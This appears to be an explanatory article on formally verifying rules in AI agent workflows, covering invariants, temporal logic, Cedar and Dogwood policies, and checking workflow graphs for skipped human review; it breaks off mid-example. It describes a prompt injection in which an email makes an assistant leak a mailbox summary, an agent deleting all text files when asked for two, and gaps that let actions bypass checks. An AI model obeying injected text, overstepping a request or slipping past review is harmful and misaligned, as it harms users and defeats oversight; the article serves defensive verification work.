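# Formal verification of invariants in AI agent workflows, and when to stop for human review

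## What an invariant is, and what it means to verify an agent workflow

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system obeys a stated rule in every possible run. Engineers have long applied it to processors, communication protocols and programs with many parts running at once, but its use on AI agents is recent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) covers 38 studies on specifying, checking or enforcing rules for agents, drawn from a search of six databases for work published since 2022.

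In this field, an agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing and calling tools. A tool call is a structured request, containing a tool's name and arguments, that reads or changes something outside the model. It might look up a record, move money or send an email. An agent's workflow consists of the steps, tools, branches and human decisions through which it carries out a task.

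Some tool calls have effects that nobody can undo. Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* describes an email assistant with two harmless-looking tools, one that fetches mail and one that sends it. The user asks for a summary of her inbox, but one message contains an instruction to send a summary of the mailbox to an outside address without telling her. Language models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data, so the assistant sends the summary to the attacker. An audit of the logs would reveal the leak but not reverse it. A rule against sending mail summaries outside therefore has to block the email before it is sent, whatever text the inbox contains.

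### States, steps and traces

Proving something about a workflow requires a mathematical description of what it does. In *Teaching Concurrency*, Lamport (2009) recommends treating a computation as a sequence of states, where each step is a transition from one state to the next. Two things then describe the whole system: the set of possible starting states, and a next-state relation, which gives the states that could come directly after each state. The relation may allow many successors, so it suits a language model. Nobody can say for certain which call the model will make next, but the relation can include every call that the tools would accept.

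Take a company's customer-service agent. Its tools verify a customer's identity, read a customer's record, issue a refund and send an email. The company sets three rules:

1. Refunds to one customer total at most $500.
2. The agent verifies a customer's identity before it reads that customer's record.
3. No customer record goes to an address outside the company.

Lamport remarks that what a computing device does next depends on its current state, not on the steps it took in the past. So if a rule depends on history, the state must include the relevant part of that history. For the refund rule, the state must include a running total for each customer. For the identity rule, it must include a list of the customers whose identity the agent has verified. For the third rule, the state should include a log of emails and also mark which pieces of text came from a record, because an agent can paste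 half a record into an ordinary message.

A trace is the ordered record of actions and results in one run. For example, an agent verifies customer 17, reads that customer's record, refunds $300 and then another $150, and sends the customer a confirmation that contains nothing from the record. This trace breaks none of the rules and leaves the running total at $450.

### Proving an invariant by induction

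An invariant is a condition that holds in every state the workflow can reach. Lamport considers invariance the most important concept in concurrency, arguing that a device does the correct thing only because it maintains a correct state. Proving an invariant means showing that the condition holds in every starting state and that, if it holds in some state, it still holds after any step the next-state relation allows.

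Suppose every tool call must pass through a checkpoint, a component outside the model, before it takes effect. The checkpoint has a guard that allows a refund of *r* dollars only if *total* + *r* ≤ 500, where *total* is the amount already refunded to the customer. The claim is that *total* ≤ 500 always holds.

- **Start.** No refund has gone out, so *total* = 0, which is at most 500.
- **Step.** Assume *total* ≤ 500. If the next action is a refund of *r*, it has passed the guard, so *total* + *r* ≤ 500, and that sum is the new total. If the next action is anything else, the total does not change.

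Each step therefore preserves the condition, and so does any sequence of steps. When the total is $450 in the trace above, a $60 request fails the guard. A $50 request passes and brings the total to exactly $500, after which every further refund fails.

This proof does not refer to the language model, so it applies equally whether the amount *r* came from a careful reading of the returns policy or from an instruction that an attacker hid in an email.

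Induction can also fail for a true rule. Suppose the company wants to keep *paid*, the money that has actually left its account, at or below $500, but the guard reads a ledger entry, *total*. A state with *paid* = 500 and *total* = 0 satisfies the rule, but the guard allows a $100 refund, and the next state breaks the rule. Even if no run ever reaches that first state, the induction step fails because *paid* ≤ 500 does not exclude it. The solution is to prove the stronger condition that *paid* = *total* and *total* ≤ 500. This condition holds at the start, every refund adds *r* to both amounts, and the condition excludes the problematic state. Cousot (2016) shows that a property holds in all reachable states exactly when it follows from some condition that is true at the start and that every transition preserves. Much of the work of verification is finding that condition.

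Attempting the proof can reveal faults in the design. If the payment and the ledger update are separate steps, *paid* = *total* is false between them. Two calls for $300 that arrive together can then each read a total of zero, pass the guard and pay out, so the customer receives $600. The proof succeeds only if the check, the payment and the update form one indivisible step.

Some of the information in the state is also assumed to be correct. For example, the list of verified customers contains whoever the identity tool reported as verified. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a trade report on an Amazon Web Services service that checks agents' tool calls against formal rules, the analyst Frank Dickson points out that the service's proofs assume tools report accurately what they did. The proofs don't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified".

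### Safety and liveness

All three of the company's rules are safety properties. A safety property is a rule whose violation shows at a definite point in a trace and which nothing later can repair. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this exact by treating a property *P* as the set of runs that satisfy it. Write σ for an infinite run, σᵢ for its first *i* states and β for any way of continuing. *P* is a safety property if, for every run σ,

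σ ∉ *P* ⇒ ∃*i* ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ *P*

That is, every run that breaks the rule has a finite opening after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. A run that stops also fits the definition if we treat its last state as repeating forever. The violation remains in the trace even if its practical effects are later reversed. If the agent refunds $600 and the customer sends $100 back, the company has recovered that $100, but the trace still contains a state in which the total was $600.

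The identity rule concerns the order of two events, but it can be written as a condition on a single state if the state includes the list of verified customers. The condition is that every customer whose record the agent has read is on that list.

Compare the rule that the agent eventually answers every complaint. A complaint that has waited three weeks does not break it, because the answer may come tomorrow. This is a liveness property, and Alpern and Schneider define it as one where every finite opening α has some continuation that satisfies the rule:

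∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ *P*

Their list of examples includes "guaranteed service", under which every request eventually receives service. Adding a deadline changes the classification. "The agent answers every complaint within five days" is a safety property, because a violation occurs at a definite time. In practice, the end of a run also changes the classification. Dantas and colleagues assume that an agent's plan is a finite sequence of actions and judge rules on the finite trace it produces. Once the trace is finished, the agent either answered the complaint or did not. While the run continues, an unanswered complaint may still be answered.

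Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "The agent issues the refund, and reads no other customer's record until it has" combines a safety property (the agent reads no other record before the refund) with a liveness property (the refund eventually happens). Alpern and Schneider (1986) showed in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* that the two need different proofs. Proving the safety property requires an invariant, while proving the liveness property requires a well-foundedness argument, which finds a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot do so forever, such as the number of complaints ahead of this one in the queue.

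This difference matters for agents because a checkpoint can withhold a refund but cannot make a model write an answer. A proof that the queue keeps shrinking has to assume that the model produces the required output. Checks outside the model can therefore guarantee only the safety half. But an agent can satisfy safety rules by doing nothing, since a customer-service agent that never calls a tool obeys all three rules. Dantas and colleagues therefore judge enforcement by the safe success rate, the share of tasks completed both correctly and without breaking a rule.

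### Proofs, tests and long runs

A proof covers every possible case, whereas a test covers only the cases someone chose to run. If refunds come in whole dollars, there are 2⁵⁰⁰ different sequences of refunds that stay within $500, a number with 151 digits, even without counting the other actions the agent could take in between. The induction above covers all of these sequences in two short steps. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) recalls finding around 1973 that programs whose parts run at the same time had so many possible executions that the only way to ensure an algorithm worked was to prove it.

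Developers of language models mostly rely on evaluations, which are sets of test tasks. Meijer argues that evaluations share a long-known limitation of software testing, because they can show that harmful behavior is present but not that it is absent. He adds that because the models are random, an evaluation resembles what programmers call a flaky test, which can pass today and fail tomorrow on the same code.

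Small error rates add up over a long run. If each step goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* steps all go right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At one error in a thousand steps:

| Steps in the run | Chance of no error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

Matt Garman, the CEO of Amazon Web Services, used the middle case in a December 2026 keynote to explain why companies hesitate to let agents run unattended. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, reports his figure as about 35%; the exact value of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is 36.8%. To finish 1,000 steps without error nine times in ten, an agent would need an error rate of roughly one in 9,500 steps.

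The formula is a rough approximation. Errors in real agents tend to cluster, because a model that misreads one kind of request will misread it again, and for the same average error rate, clustering leaves more runs with no errors. Agents also notice and correct some of their mistakes. Reliability still falls as runs get longer, however, so a test suite that measures a 0.1% failure rate per step gives little assurance about a run of a thousand steps. An inductive proof does not weaken with length, because the same argument covers the step from the first action to the second and the step from action 999 to action 1,000.

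The guard on refunds rules out a total above $500, but it doesn't stop an agent from refunding $80 where the company owed $8, because none of the three rules mentions the correct amount. Proof therefore does not turn the 37% into 100%. Garman said of the new service, Greenlight, that the logic leaves an agent no way to break a specified rule, but this guarantee covers only the rules that have been specified. Dickson cautions in the CBINEWS report that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent with itself, but not that it is the right rulebook. The proof will not detect an error made in translating a company's policy into formulas.

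### When to check, and what a check can return

Verification can happen before a workflow runs, before each action, or after the run ends. The three example rules show why these are different jobs.

Before the run, a verifier can check only the workflow's design, because the agent has not acted yet. *Agentproof* (2026) treats the workflow as a graph whose nodes are steps, and extracts it automatically from the software framework in which the developer built the agent. The identity rule then requires every path that leads to reading a record to pass through the identity check first. A program can examine every path without running the agent. The method suits properties of the graph that do not depend on what text the model generates. It suits the refund rule less well, because the agent chooses the amounts during the run.

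Checks before each action fill that gap. Meijer compares this to array indexing in Java, which verifies much of a program in advance but cannot determine how large an index will be, so it checks each one as the program runs. For an agent, a monitor follows the trace and gives a verdict on the next tool call.

Checks after the run are too late to prevent violations, but they can find ones that earlier checks did not cover and determine whether the agent answered the complaint. One part of *Lean4Agent* (2026) verifies a workflow's design under stated assumptions before deployment, and another verifies the recorded trajectory of a run.

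A check at any of these moments can end in three ways. It may *prove* the rule, meaning that the rule holds in every case the check covers. It may *refute* the rule, ideally with a trace that shows the violation, such as two refunds of $300 in a workflow without the guard. Or it may leave the rule *undecided*.

A checker is sound if every rule it reports as "proved" holds, and complete if it reports "proved" for every rule that holds. Suppose a checker tries every run of up to 20 refunds of $25 each, finds no total above $500, and reports "proved". If the workflow has no guard, a twenty-first refund brings the total to $525, so the checker is unsound. Suppose another workflow reads a record only when the request comes from staff, and later emails an outside address only when the request comes from a customer. No run does both, but a checker that looks at the graph and ignores the conditions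 on its branches finds a path through both steps and cannot prove the third rule. That checker may be sound, but it is incomplete, and its users will get false alarms.

For safety, soundness matters more than completeness, because an unsound checker can report "proved" for a workflow that can violate the invariant. Achieving both is often impossible. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no checker for programs in general can be sound, complete and certain to finish. A workflow with finitely many states avoids this limit in principle, but it may have too many states to search. In the literature up to May 2026, Dantas and colleagues found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable, preserved the meaning of the rules, and left the agent useful. A sound checker will therefore sometimes have to return "undecided".

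Someone then has to decide what happens to the action. Suppose the customer-service agent has read a record, written a message in its own words, and asked to send it to an outside address. Whether the message gives away anything from the record depends on its meaning, which can't be determined from the marks on copied text. Blocking the email may stop an ordinary confirmation, but allowing it means the third rule is no longer guaranteed. A person could read the message and decide in a few seconds, which is the case for escalation, which means pausing the workflow and passing the decision to a person. Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst at Infotech, raises a similar question about Greenlight in the CBINEWS report, asking whether an action that no rule covers will go ahead, stop or go to a person. Meijer warns that users who must approve every tool call soon start to click "Allow" without reading,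 so a workable escalation rule has to pick out the undecided actions that are worth a reviewer's time.

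## Turning plain-language rules into formal invariants

Companies write their rules for people, who fill the gaps with common sense. A checkpoint can apply only a formula, so a person or a program has to translate each rule into one first. Dantas and colleagues identify this step as the bottleneck in verifying agents. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) take a similar view of software in general in *The proof is in the spec*. They argue that, with AI doing much of the work of constructing proofs, the hard part is now deciding what to prove and under which assumptions.

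### Limits on state and the order of actions

The refund cap needs only a condition on the current state. If refunded(*c*) is the total refunded so far to customer *c*, the rule is

□ ∀*c*: refunded(*c*) ≤ 500

The sign ∀ means "for every", and the box (□) means "always" in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order and time. Wayne (2026) explains its main operators with traffic lights in *What TLA+ can and can't check*. "Always *P*" is true if *P* holds in the current state and every later one. For example, *P* could be "at most one light is green". "Eventually *P*", written ◇*P*, is true if *P* holds now or in some later state. A prime mark refers to the next state, so "light is green and light′ is red" describes a change from green to red.

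Logicians first defined these operators for runs that never end. Agent traces are finite, so Dantas and colleagues use a version called LTL*f*, in which "always" means at every position up to the last and "eventually" means at some position up to the last.

A rule about order is often easiest to write by looking backward. Let ◆*P* mean that *P* holds now or held at some earlier position. The rule that the agent verifies a customer before reading the record becomes

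□ ∀*c*: (read(*c*) → ◆verified(*c*))

Here read(*c*) is true at the position where the agent reads the record, and verified(*c*) is true where the identity tool returns "verified" for that customer. A checkpoint can evaluate the formula as soon as the agent asks to read, because the answer depends only on the past. In practice, the checkpoint evaluates ◆verified(*c*) by checking whether *c* is on the list of verified customers.

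### Data flow

The rule about customer records concerns where information goes, so the formula has to connect a source with a destination. Meijer writes such a policy for the email assistant. The source is the result of the tool that fetches mail, the destination is the body of an outgoing email, and the policy forbids any flow between them when the recipient is outside the company's domain. For customer records, the same idea gives

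□ (send(*to*, *body*) ∧ *to* ∉ Company → record ∉ labels(*body*))

Each piece of text has labels that identify its sources. When a tool combines two texts, the result gets the labels of both, so a summary of a customer record keeps the label "record".

The difficult choice is how labels pass through the language model. If only copied text keeps its label, a paraphrase of the record can leave the company. If everything the model writes after reading a record gets the label, the rule also blocks a message containing only "Your refund is on its way." The plain-language rule doesn't settle either case, so whoever writes the formula has to decide before it has a definite meaning.

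### Frame conditions

A frame condition states what an action must leave unchanged. Meijer gives the example of an agent with a tool, `delete_file`, that accepts patterns such as `*.txt`, which matches every text file. A user asks the agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt. One call with `*.txt` makes a shorter plan than two separate calls, and the model may choose it.

Write FS for the set of files before the plan runs and FS′ for the set afterward. The obvious formula for the request is

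foo.txt ∉ FS′ ∧ bar.txt ∉ FS′

Deleting every text file makes this formula true, so a verifier would approve the plan. A human developer would know to spare the other files, but the formula doesn't mention them. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified this kind of anomaly in 1969, and it became known as the frame problem. The missing condition is

∀*f*: *f* ∉ {foo.txt, bar.txt} → (*f* ∈ FS′ ↔ *f* ∈ FS)

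If notes.txt existed before, it must exist afterward, so the plan with `*.txt` now fails. The tool's description also needs a frame condition specifying that files that do not match the pattern stay unchanged. Without it, even the plan with two separate calls would fail verification, because the verifier could not rule out that deleting foo.txt also removes notes.txt.

These conditions protect files only from deletion. A plan that emptied notes.txt without deleting it would pass, so a fuller version would also require the contents of the remaining files to stay the same.

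The inductive proof of the refund cap also relied on the frame condition that only refunds change the customer's total. The condition holds only if the company has correctly identified every tool that pays money out.

### Cedar and Dogwood

Most companies would write a checkpoint's rules in a policy language, which resembles ordinary program code, rather than in the notation above. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has two kinds of policy, "permit" and "forbid". Each covers a principal (the user or role making the request), an action (for an agent, a tool call) and a resource, and may add conditions. The checkpoint blocks every request that no policy permits, and a "forbid" always overrides a "permit".

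AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that Cedar has no loops and keeps no state, so evaluation always finishes and identical requests always get the same decision. These restrictions also let a program turn the policies into mathematical formulas and analyze them.

Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so a rule that limits each refund to $500 still allows two refunds of $300. It also can't express "verify before reading", because a request to read contains no history. AWS released a second language, Dogwood, in the summer of 2026 to fill this gap. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Dogwood is based on metric first-order temporal logic. "Metric" means rules can measure time, and "first-order" means they can refer to particular values, such as one customer's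 number. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy.

In Dogwood, the identity rule would look like this:

```
permit ( principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"read_record", resource )
when temporal {
    formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"check_id"::response{
        input.customer: context.input.customer,
        output.verified: true
    }
};
```

The word `formerly` corresponds to ◆. The line about the customer requires the earlier check to concern the same person as the current request, so verifying customer 17 does not permit access to customer 18's record. The original rule had no time limit, but AWS's product documentation, *Temporal policies*, requires one of at most 24 hours for each condition, so the translator has to choose a limit that the policy's author never gave.

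Dogwood can also make an action depend on a person's approval. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* includes a bank's rule that a refund above $500 needs a supervisor's approval for that charge within the previous 30 minutes. The policy forbids refunds above $500 unless the history contains a response from the approval tool with "approved" set to true and the same charge number. If the translator left out the charge number, one approval would authorize refunds above $500 on any charge for 30 minutes.

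Each event in the history has a type. A request records that the agent attempted a call, and a response records that a permitted call finished. InfoQ describes AWS's example of a $5,000 cap on transfers, in which three $2,000 transfers arrive before any has finished. A policy that adds up responses gets a total of $0 and allows all three, while one that adds up requests reaches $6,000 at the third and blocks it. Simultaneous $300 refunds could defeat the ledger in the same way, but in AWS's example the error is writing "response" instead of "request" in the specification.

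Counting requests has its own drawback, because blocked attempts also count toward the cap. If an agent mistakenly requests a $600 refund under a $500 cap, it can't refund that customer even $20 until that request falls outside the time window.

Dogwood can't enforce the company's own cap exactly, because the cap limits the total refunded to a customer over all time, while Dogwood adds up events only within one session and over at most 24 hours. The total restarts at zero when a customer returns in a new session. AWS lists caps across sessions among the rules that can't be made to work by rephrasing them, so the company would have to keep the running total in its own ledger and enforce the cap there.

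Other rules fail for different reasons. "Act in the customer's best financial interest" specifies no action or condition to check. "Redact Social Security numbers before storing the note" would require the checkpoint to change a request, but it can only allow or block one. A ban on wire transfers at weekends is precise, but Dogwood cannot check the day of the week.

Dogwood's extra expressiveness also makes policies harder to analyze. Cedar's tools for analyzing policies mathematically do not work on conditions about history. InfoQ gives this as AWS's reason for creating a separate language. AWS's newer service Greenlight, however, searches possible orders of tool calls for violations before a rule takes effect, according to Dickson in the CBINEWS report.

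### Two translations that go wrong

A formula can be technically valid and still express a different rule from the one intended. For example, someone might translate "The agent verifies a customer's identity before it reads that customer's record" as ◇*V* ∧ ◇*R*, where *V* holds when the identity tool returns "verified" for customer 17 and *R* holds when the agent reads that customer's record. This formula requires both events to happen at some point but doesn't specify their order, so a trace in which the agent reads the record first and verifies the customer afterward satisfies it.

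A second attempt might add the order with ◇(*V* ∧ ◇*R*), which holds if the agent verifies at some point and reads at that point or later. This formula rejects the first bad trace but accepts one in which the agent reads, verifies and reads again.

| Trace | ◇*V* ∧ ◇*R* | ◇(*V* ∧ ◇*R*) | □(*R* → ◆*V*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| verify, read | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| read, verify | accepts | rejects | rejects |
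| read, verify, read | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| verify only | rejects | rejects | accepts |

The last row shows the opposite error. An agent that verifies a caller and never reads the record has not broken the rule, but both faulty formulas reject the run. They require events to happen, whereas the original rule only forbids reading too early. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, the translator has turned a safety property into a liveness property. A checkpoint enforcing either faulty formula would never have a reason to block a read, since a sequence that satisfies the formula could still follow.

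The other example involves no difficulty with time. A company decides that every refund needs a supervisor's approval, and the translator writes

□ ∀*x*: (issue_refund(*x*) → ◆approved(*x*))

where *x* is the charge. But the agent has another tool, issue_credit, which pays money to the customer under a different name. A run that issues a $400 credit without approval satisfies the formula, because it contains no call to issue_refund. The logic is correct, and the error lies in equating the English word "refund" with one tool. Dickson describes a similar gap in the CBINEWS report, where a rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another spelling.

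Blocking by default helps if the company permits each tool by name, since nobody would have permitted issue_credit. It doesn't help if one team has permitted all the customer-service tools and another team later forbids unapproved refunds. A more robust rule refers to the effect instead of the tool:

□ ∀*c*: (paid′(*c*) > paid(*c*) → ◆approved(*c*))

Whenever the amount paid to a customer is about to rise, someone must have approved a payment to that customer. This version covers issue_credit and any payment tool the company adds later, as long as someone records which tools change *paid*. However, it no longer ties the approval to a particular charge, and a careful translator would restore that link.

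### How often language models translate correctly

Language models now do much of this translation, which is called autoformalization. Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues describe how the term has spread from mathematics to any task that turns natural language into logic a program can verify. AWS's system for Dogwood first splits a policy document into single rules and sets aside those Dogwood can't express. A model translates the rest, and a compiler checks that each policy follows the grammar and uses only names that exist. If the compiler finds an error, the model tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

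Both mistranslations above could pass such a process because they use real names in grammatical formulas. Valid but incorrect translations were common in Planetarium, a benchmark for translating English into the Planning Domain Definition Language, which programmers use to describe a starting state and a goal for an automatic planner. Of the translations by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 96.1% were valid but only 24.8% were correct. Dantas and colleagues give a range of 24.8% to 34.2% correct for language models on this kind of task.

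Those percentages are dated, since GPT-4o is several generations old, and they come from planning problems, which differ from rules for a checkpoint. Recent models can write useful formal descriptions. Tolmach and Klaus discuss a September 2026 post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had the model Opus 5.5 formalize the code of Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of proposed fixes for bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus think the bugs are real and the method is excellent for finding them, but they deny that such a run shows that the code is correct.

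Cherny's result also counts bugs found, not translations that kept their meaning. The model started from code, which already has a precise meaning, whereas a refund policy may not have one. Planetarium still shows that a high rate of valid output does not indicate how much of that output is correct.

### Catching a wrong translation

Errors are easiest to find before anyone writes a formula. AWS advises rule writers to settle whether a rule concerns attempts or outcomes, how far back it looks, whose actions it counts and exactly where its threshold lies, since "more than three" and "at least three" differ by one action. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* also warns against conditions of the form "A or B and C", such as "Allow a refund if the customer is a member or the item is faulty and the item has come back." A member who has kept the item gets a refund if the return condition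 applies only to faulty items, but not if it applies to everyone.

A translation tool can raise such questions itself. Cosler, Hahn and colleagues built *nl2spec* (2023), which uses a language model to match each part of a formula with the words it came from. The user can then correct one part without working through the whole formula. This works when the wording is unclear, but "Every refund needs approval" is clear English, so nobody would think to ask about issue_credit.

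Automated checks can find errors that people overlook. Cedar's analyzer turns each policy into a formula for a solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of values satisfies a set of formulas. In one of AWS's examples, a policy permits refunds when a customer's tier is both Gold and Platinum. No customer can have both tiers, so the policy permits nothing, and the author probably meant "or". Another policy permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which covers every order. Vacuity checks find conditions like these, which either no case can meet or every case meets.

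The analyzer also compares policies with one another. If one policy permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers and another forbids refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers, the first has no effect, because "forbid" overrides "permit". But all these checks are designed to detect policies that are defective by any standard. The formula ◇*V* ∧ ◇*R* would pass them, because it is true of some traces, false of others, and conflicts with nothing.

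Replaying old traces tests a rule against what agents have done. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams using Greenlight can see which recorded calls a proposed change would block before they accept it. AWS's checkpoint can also log a Dogwood policy's decisions without enforcing them. These tests quickly expose rules that are too strict. For example, if the refund tool counts in cents, a limit of 500 blocks every refund above $5, and replaying last month's refunds would make the mistake obvious.

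Replay is much weaker at finding rules that are too loose. Suppose every recorded run verifies the customer and then reads the record. All three formulas in the table accept all of these runs, so replay can't distinguish the correct rule from the two wrong ones. To tell them apart, a program can generate short traces on which two candidate formulas give different verdicts, such as "read, verify". The policy's owner can then decide which verdict is right without knowing any logic. This method still compares only the candidates someone has proposed, so if every candidate omits issue_credit, no generated trace will reveal the omission.

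That leaves a person to approve the result. AWS returns each Dogwood policy beside the sentence it came from and leaves the document's owner to judge what the policy means. But reading alone can mislead. In one AWS example, a discount policy makes an exception for limited-edition products, and an edit narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The edited policy allows more, even though the added condition looks like a restriction. An order for 73 limited-edition items used to fail and now passes. Cedar's analyzer automatically labels the new policy "more permissive".

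There may also be no single person qualified to review the rule. The head of customer service knows that a credit is a kind of refund but may not follow a formula with nested conditions, while the engineer who can follow it may never have heard of issue_credit. Sign-off works better when both review the rule together, using a full list of the agent's tools.

### Can anyone know that a translation is right?

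André Platzer, a logician at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, objects that nobody can ever know whether a translation from English is right. *On The Relationship of AI And Programs* (Kamburjan, 2023) says he designs programming languages with logics that provide proofs as correctness guarantees, so his objection does not come from a general distrust of proof.

A proof connects one formal statement to another. Proving that a formula matches an English sentence would therefore first require a formal statement of what the sentence means, and writing that statement is the original task. A second language model can translate the formula back into English, but someone still has to judge whether that translation means the same as the original sentence.

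Even an example that experts present as correct involves choices about meaning. Cosler and colleagues use the requirement that two grants "do not hold at the same time until it is allowed". Their tool translates this, in the notation above, as □(¬(*g*₀ ∧ *g*₁) U *a*), where U means "until" and *a* means "allowed". Under the usual definition of "until", permission must eventually arrive, which the English may not imply. The formula also lets the two grants coincide only at moments when permission is in force, but the English could equally mean that permission, once given, lasts.

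The best reply is to accept the objection and treat the formula as the company's actual rule, with the English as an explanation of it. The company can then investigate whether it wants this rule by looking at which runs the formula allows and which it blocks. Tolmach and Klaus add that formalizing forces people and models to reason explicitly about behavior and assumptions. For example, a company that has to choose whether its formula refers to requests or responses learns that its refund policy never addressed failed payments.

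If the policy stays in English, the agent still has to interpret it at every call, perhaps differently each time, and nobody can check its interpretation in advance. A wrong formula at least gives the same wrong answer to the same case, so the company can find the error and correct it once.

This reply is convincing for rules that a company makes for itself, such as a refund cap. It is much weaker when the company must follow English text that someone else wrote. LoanLogics, a mortgage-audit firm that Pogorelec lists among Greenlight's early users, wants to check agents against thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. LoanLogics can't declare its own formula to be the regulation. If a regulator later reads a sentence differently, the proof will still be valid for the formula, but it won't show that the agent follows the rule as the regulator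 reads it.

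## Checking a workflow or plan before it runs

Once a rule is written as a formula, a program can check it before the agent makes its first tool call. How much the program can check depends on how much is fixed by then. Some developers lay out the whole workflow in advance as a graph, and some agents write a complete plan before they act. Other agents choose each step as they go, so only their tools and permissions are fixed beforehand.

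### Searching the workflow graph

Developers usually build agents on a framework, a software library that runs the steps and passes results between them. *Agentproof* extracts the graph from workflows built on LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit. It labels each node by kind, such as a model call, a tool, a human step or a router, which chooses between branches. Older checkers can verify the same properties, but someone first has to describe the workflow in the checker's own language, which takes about 60 lines for an email workflow with eight nodes.

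Suppose the customer-service company requires a supervisor to review every refund, and a developer builds this workflow for complaints:

```
start → classify → route
route → damaged_item → supervisor_review → issue_refund
route → late_parcel → issue_refund
issue_refund → send_email → end
```

The branch for late parcels skips the supervisor. To find the fault automatically, a checker first turns the rule into an automaton, a small machine that changes state as events occur. This one needs three states:

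- *None*: no review is available for the next refund.
- *Ready*: a supervisor has reviewed the case.
- *Violated*: a refund has gone out without a review.

The machine starts in *none*. A review moves it to *ready*, and a refund then uses up the review and returns the machine to *none*. A refund in *none* moves it to *violated*, where it stays. Other events don't change the state.

The checker then searches the product of the graph and the automaton. Each item in this search pairs the node about to run with the automaton's state on arrival.

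| Steps from the start | Pairs the search reaches |
|---|---|
| 0 | (start, *none*) |
| 1 | (classify, *none*) |
| 2 | (route, *none*) |
| 3 | (damaged_item, *none*), (late_parcel, *none*) |
| 4 | (supervisor_review, *none*), (issue_refund, *none*) |

Running issue_refund in the state *none* violates the rule. The checker records how it reached each pair, so it can work backward and return the path start → classify → route → late_parcel → issue_refund. This path, called a witness, shows the developer which branch to repair.

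The search tracks pairs of node and state because issue_refund is safe on one branch and unsafe on the other. A search that visited each node only once might reach issue_refund through the supervisor first and then skip the other route. Pairs also keep the search finite, since nine nodes and three states make at most 27 pairs, even if the developer creates infinitely many paths by adding a loop from send_email back to classify. If the developer sends late parcels to the supervisor too, the search runs out of new pairs without reaching *violated*, which proves that the rule holds on every path in the graph.

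The proof covers only whether the review happens. If supervisor_review had "approve" and "refuse" branches that both led to issue_refund, the rule as written would still hold. To prevent refunds after a refusal, the company would need a rule about the supervisor's answer.

Agentproof uses this product search to check rules about order, but its rule language has no operator for the past, so it can't directly express "no refund before a review". One sample policy, for approving software deployments, is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, where F means "eventually". This requires approval after the deployment, although a company would normally want it before. The automaton for this form also reports a violation only if a second deployment begins while the first is still awaiting approval, so a workflow that deploys once and never asks for approval passes. The paper reports that all 15 of its policies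 fit the language, but at least this one fits only by stating a weaker rule than its name suggests. The paper acknowledges that a team writing both the language and the test policies is unlikely to propose rules that don't fit.

For human gates, Agentproof has a simpler check that does express the right order. It deletes every human node from the graph and searches again from the start. If the search can still reach a sensitive tool, some path to that tool bypasses every human node. In the example, deleting supervisor_review leaves issue_refund reachable through late_parcel, and the witness is the same as before.

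### What the study of 18 workflows found

Agentproof's developers tested it on 18 workflows they had written, each with 5 to 12 nodes. Five had structural defects. Two of these contained dead ends, including an email workflow whose drafting step wasn't connected to the sending step, so ordinary messages stopped there without an error. In another, a group of brainstorming agents passed the turn around forever because no path led to the exit. The other two had mislabeled branches and a tool step with no tool specified.

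Ten of the 18 (56%) had no human step at all. This test is weaker than the one above because it checks only whether the graph contains a human node. The complaints workflow would pass because it contains supervisor_review, even though late parcels never go there. Some of the ten workflows may also not need a human step. The developers count one of the ten as a false alarm and report a precision of 75%, which implies three clear faults and leaves six cases they regard as arguable.

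Neither percentage measures how often real workflows are faulty, because the developers chose the examples to include known mistakes. Their comparison of the graph search with test runs is more useful. They generated ten random traces for each workflow, and the search found the forbidden calls and missing follow-up steps that those traces exposed. It also found one missing review on a path that none of the ten traces had taken.

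The checks are fast enough to run whenever a developer changes the code. The structural checks took 0.04 milliseconds on a graph of 50 nodes, 4 milliseconds on 1,000 nodes and 105 milliseconds on 5,000. Running them on every change also offers some protection against sabotage. If someone with access to the workflow files adds a branch that bypasses the supervisor, the check can stop that version from going live, provided they can't also alter the checker or the build system.

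A "proved" verdict can be relied on only if the extracted graph matches the real workflow. The extractors found every node and edge in 27 test cases, but these were short examples written for the purpose. The main errors concerned human steps in LangGraph, because Agentproof identifies them by looking for "human" in the node's name. It would treat a human step called supervisor_review as a model call and raise an alarm on both branches. More seriously, it would treat a model step called humanize_reply as a human step, so a path through it to a refund would pass the check even if no person reviewed it. Marking human steps explicitly avoids both errors. Agentproof's developers consider this the most reliable option but have not yet made it the default.

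The search also ignores branch conditions, so it can raise the kind of false alarm described earlier. The study did not measure how many false alarms the search raises.

### Checking a plan that the model writes

A graph suits work that a developer can lay out in advance. For open-ended requests, Meijer proposes that the model write a new workflow each time, in a restricted format that a program can analyze. He calls the sequence "generate, verify, then execute". The plan gives each result a name and passes the names between steps, so it can be complete before any tool runs. For a small refund, it might look like this:

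```
1. verify(customer 17), and stop if this fails
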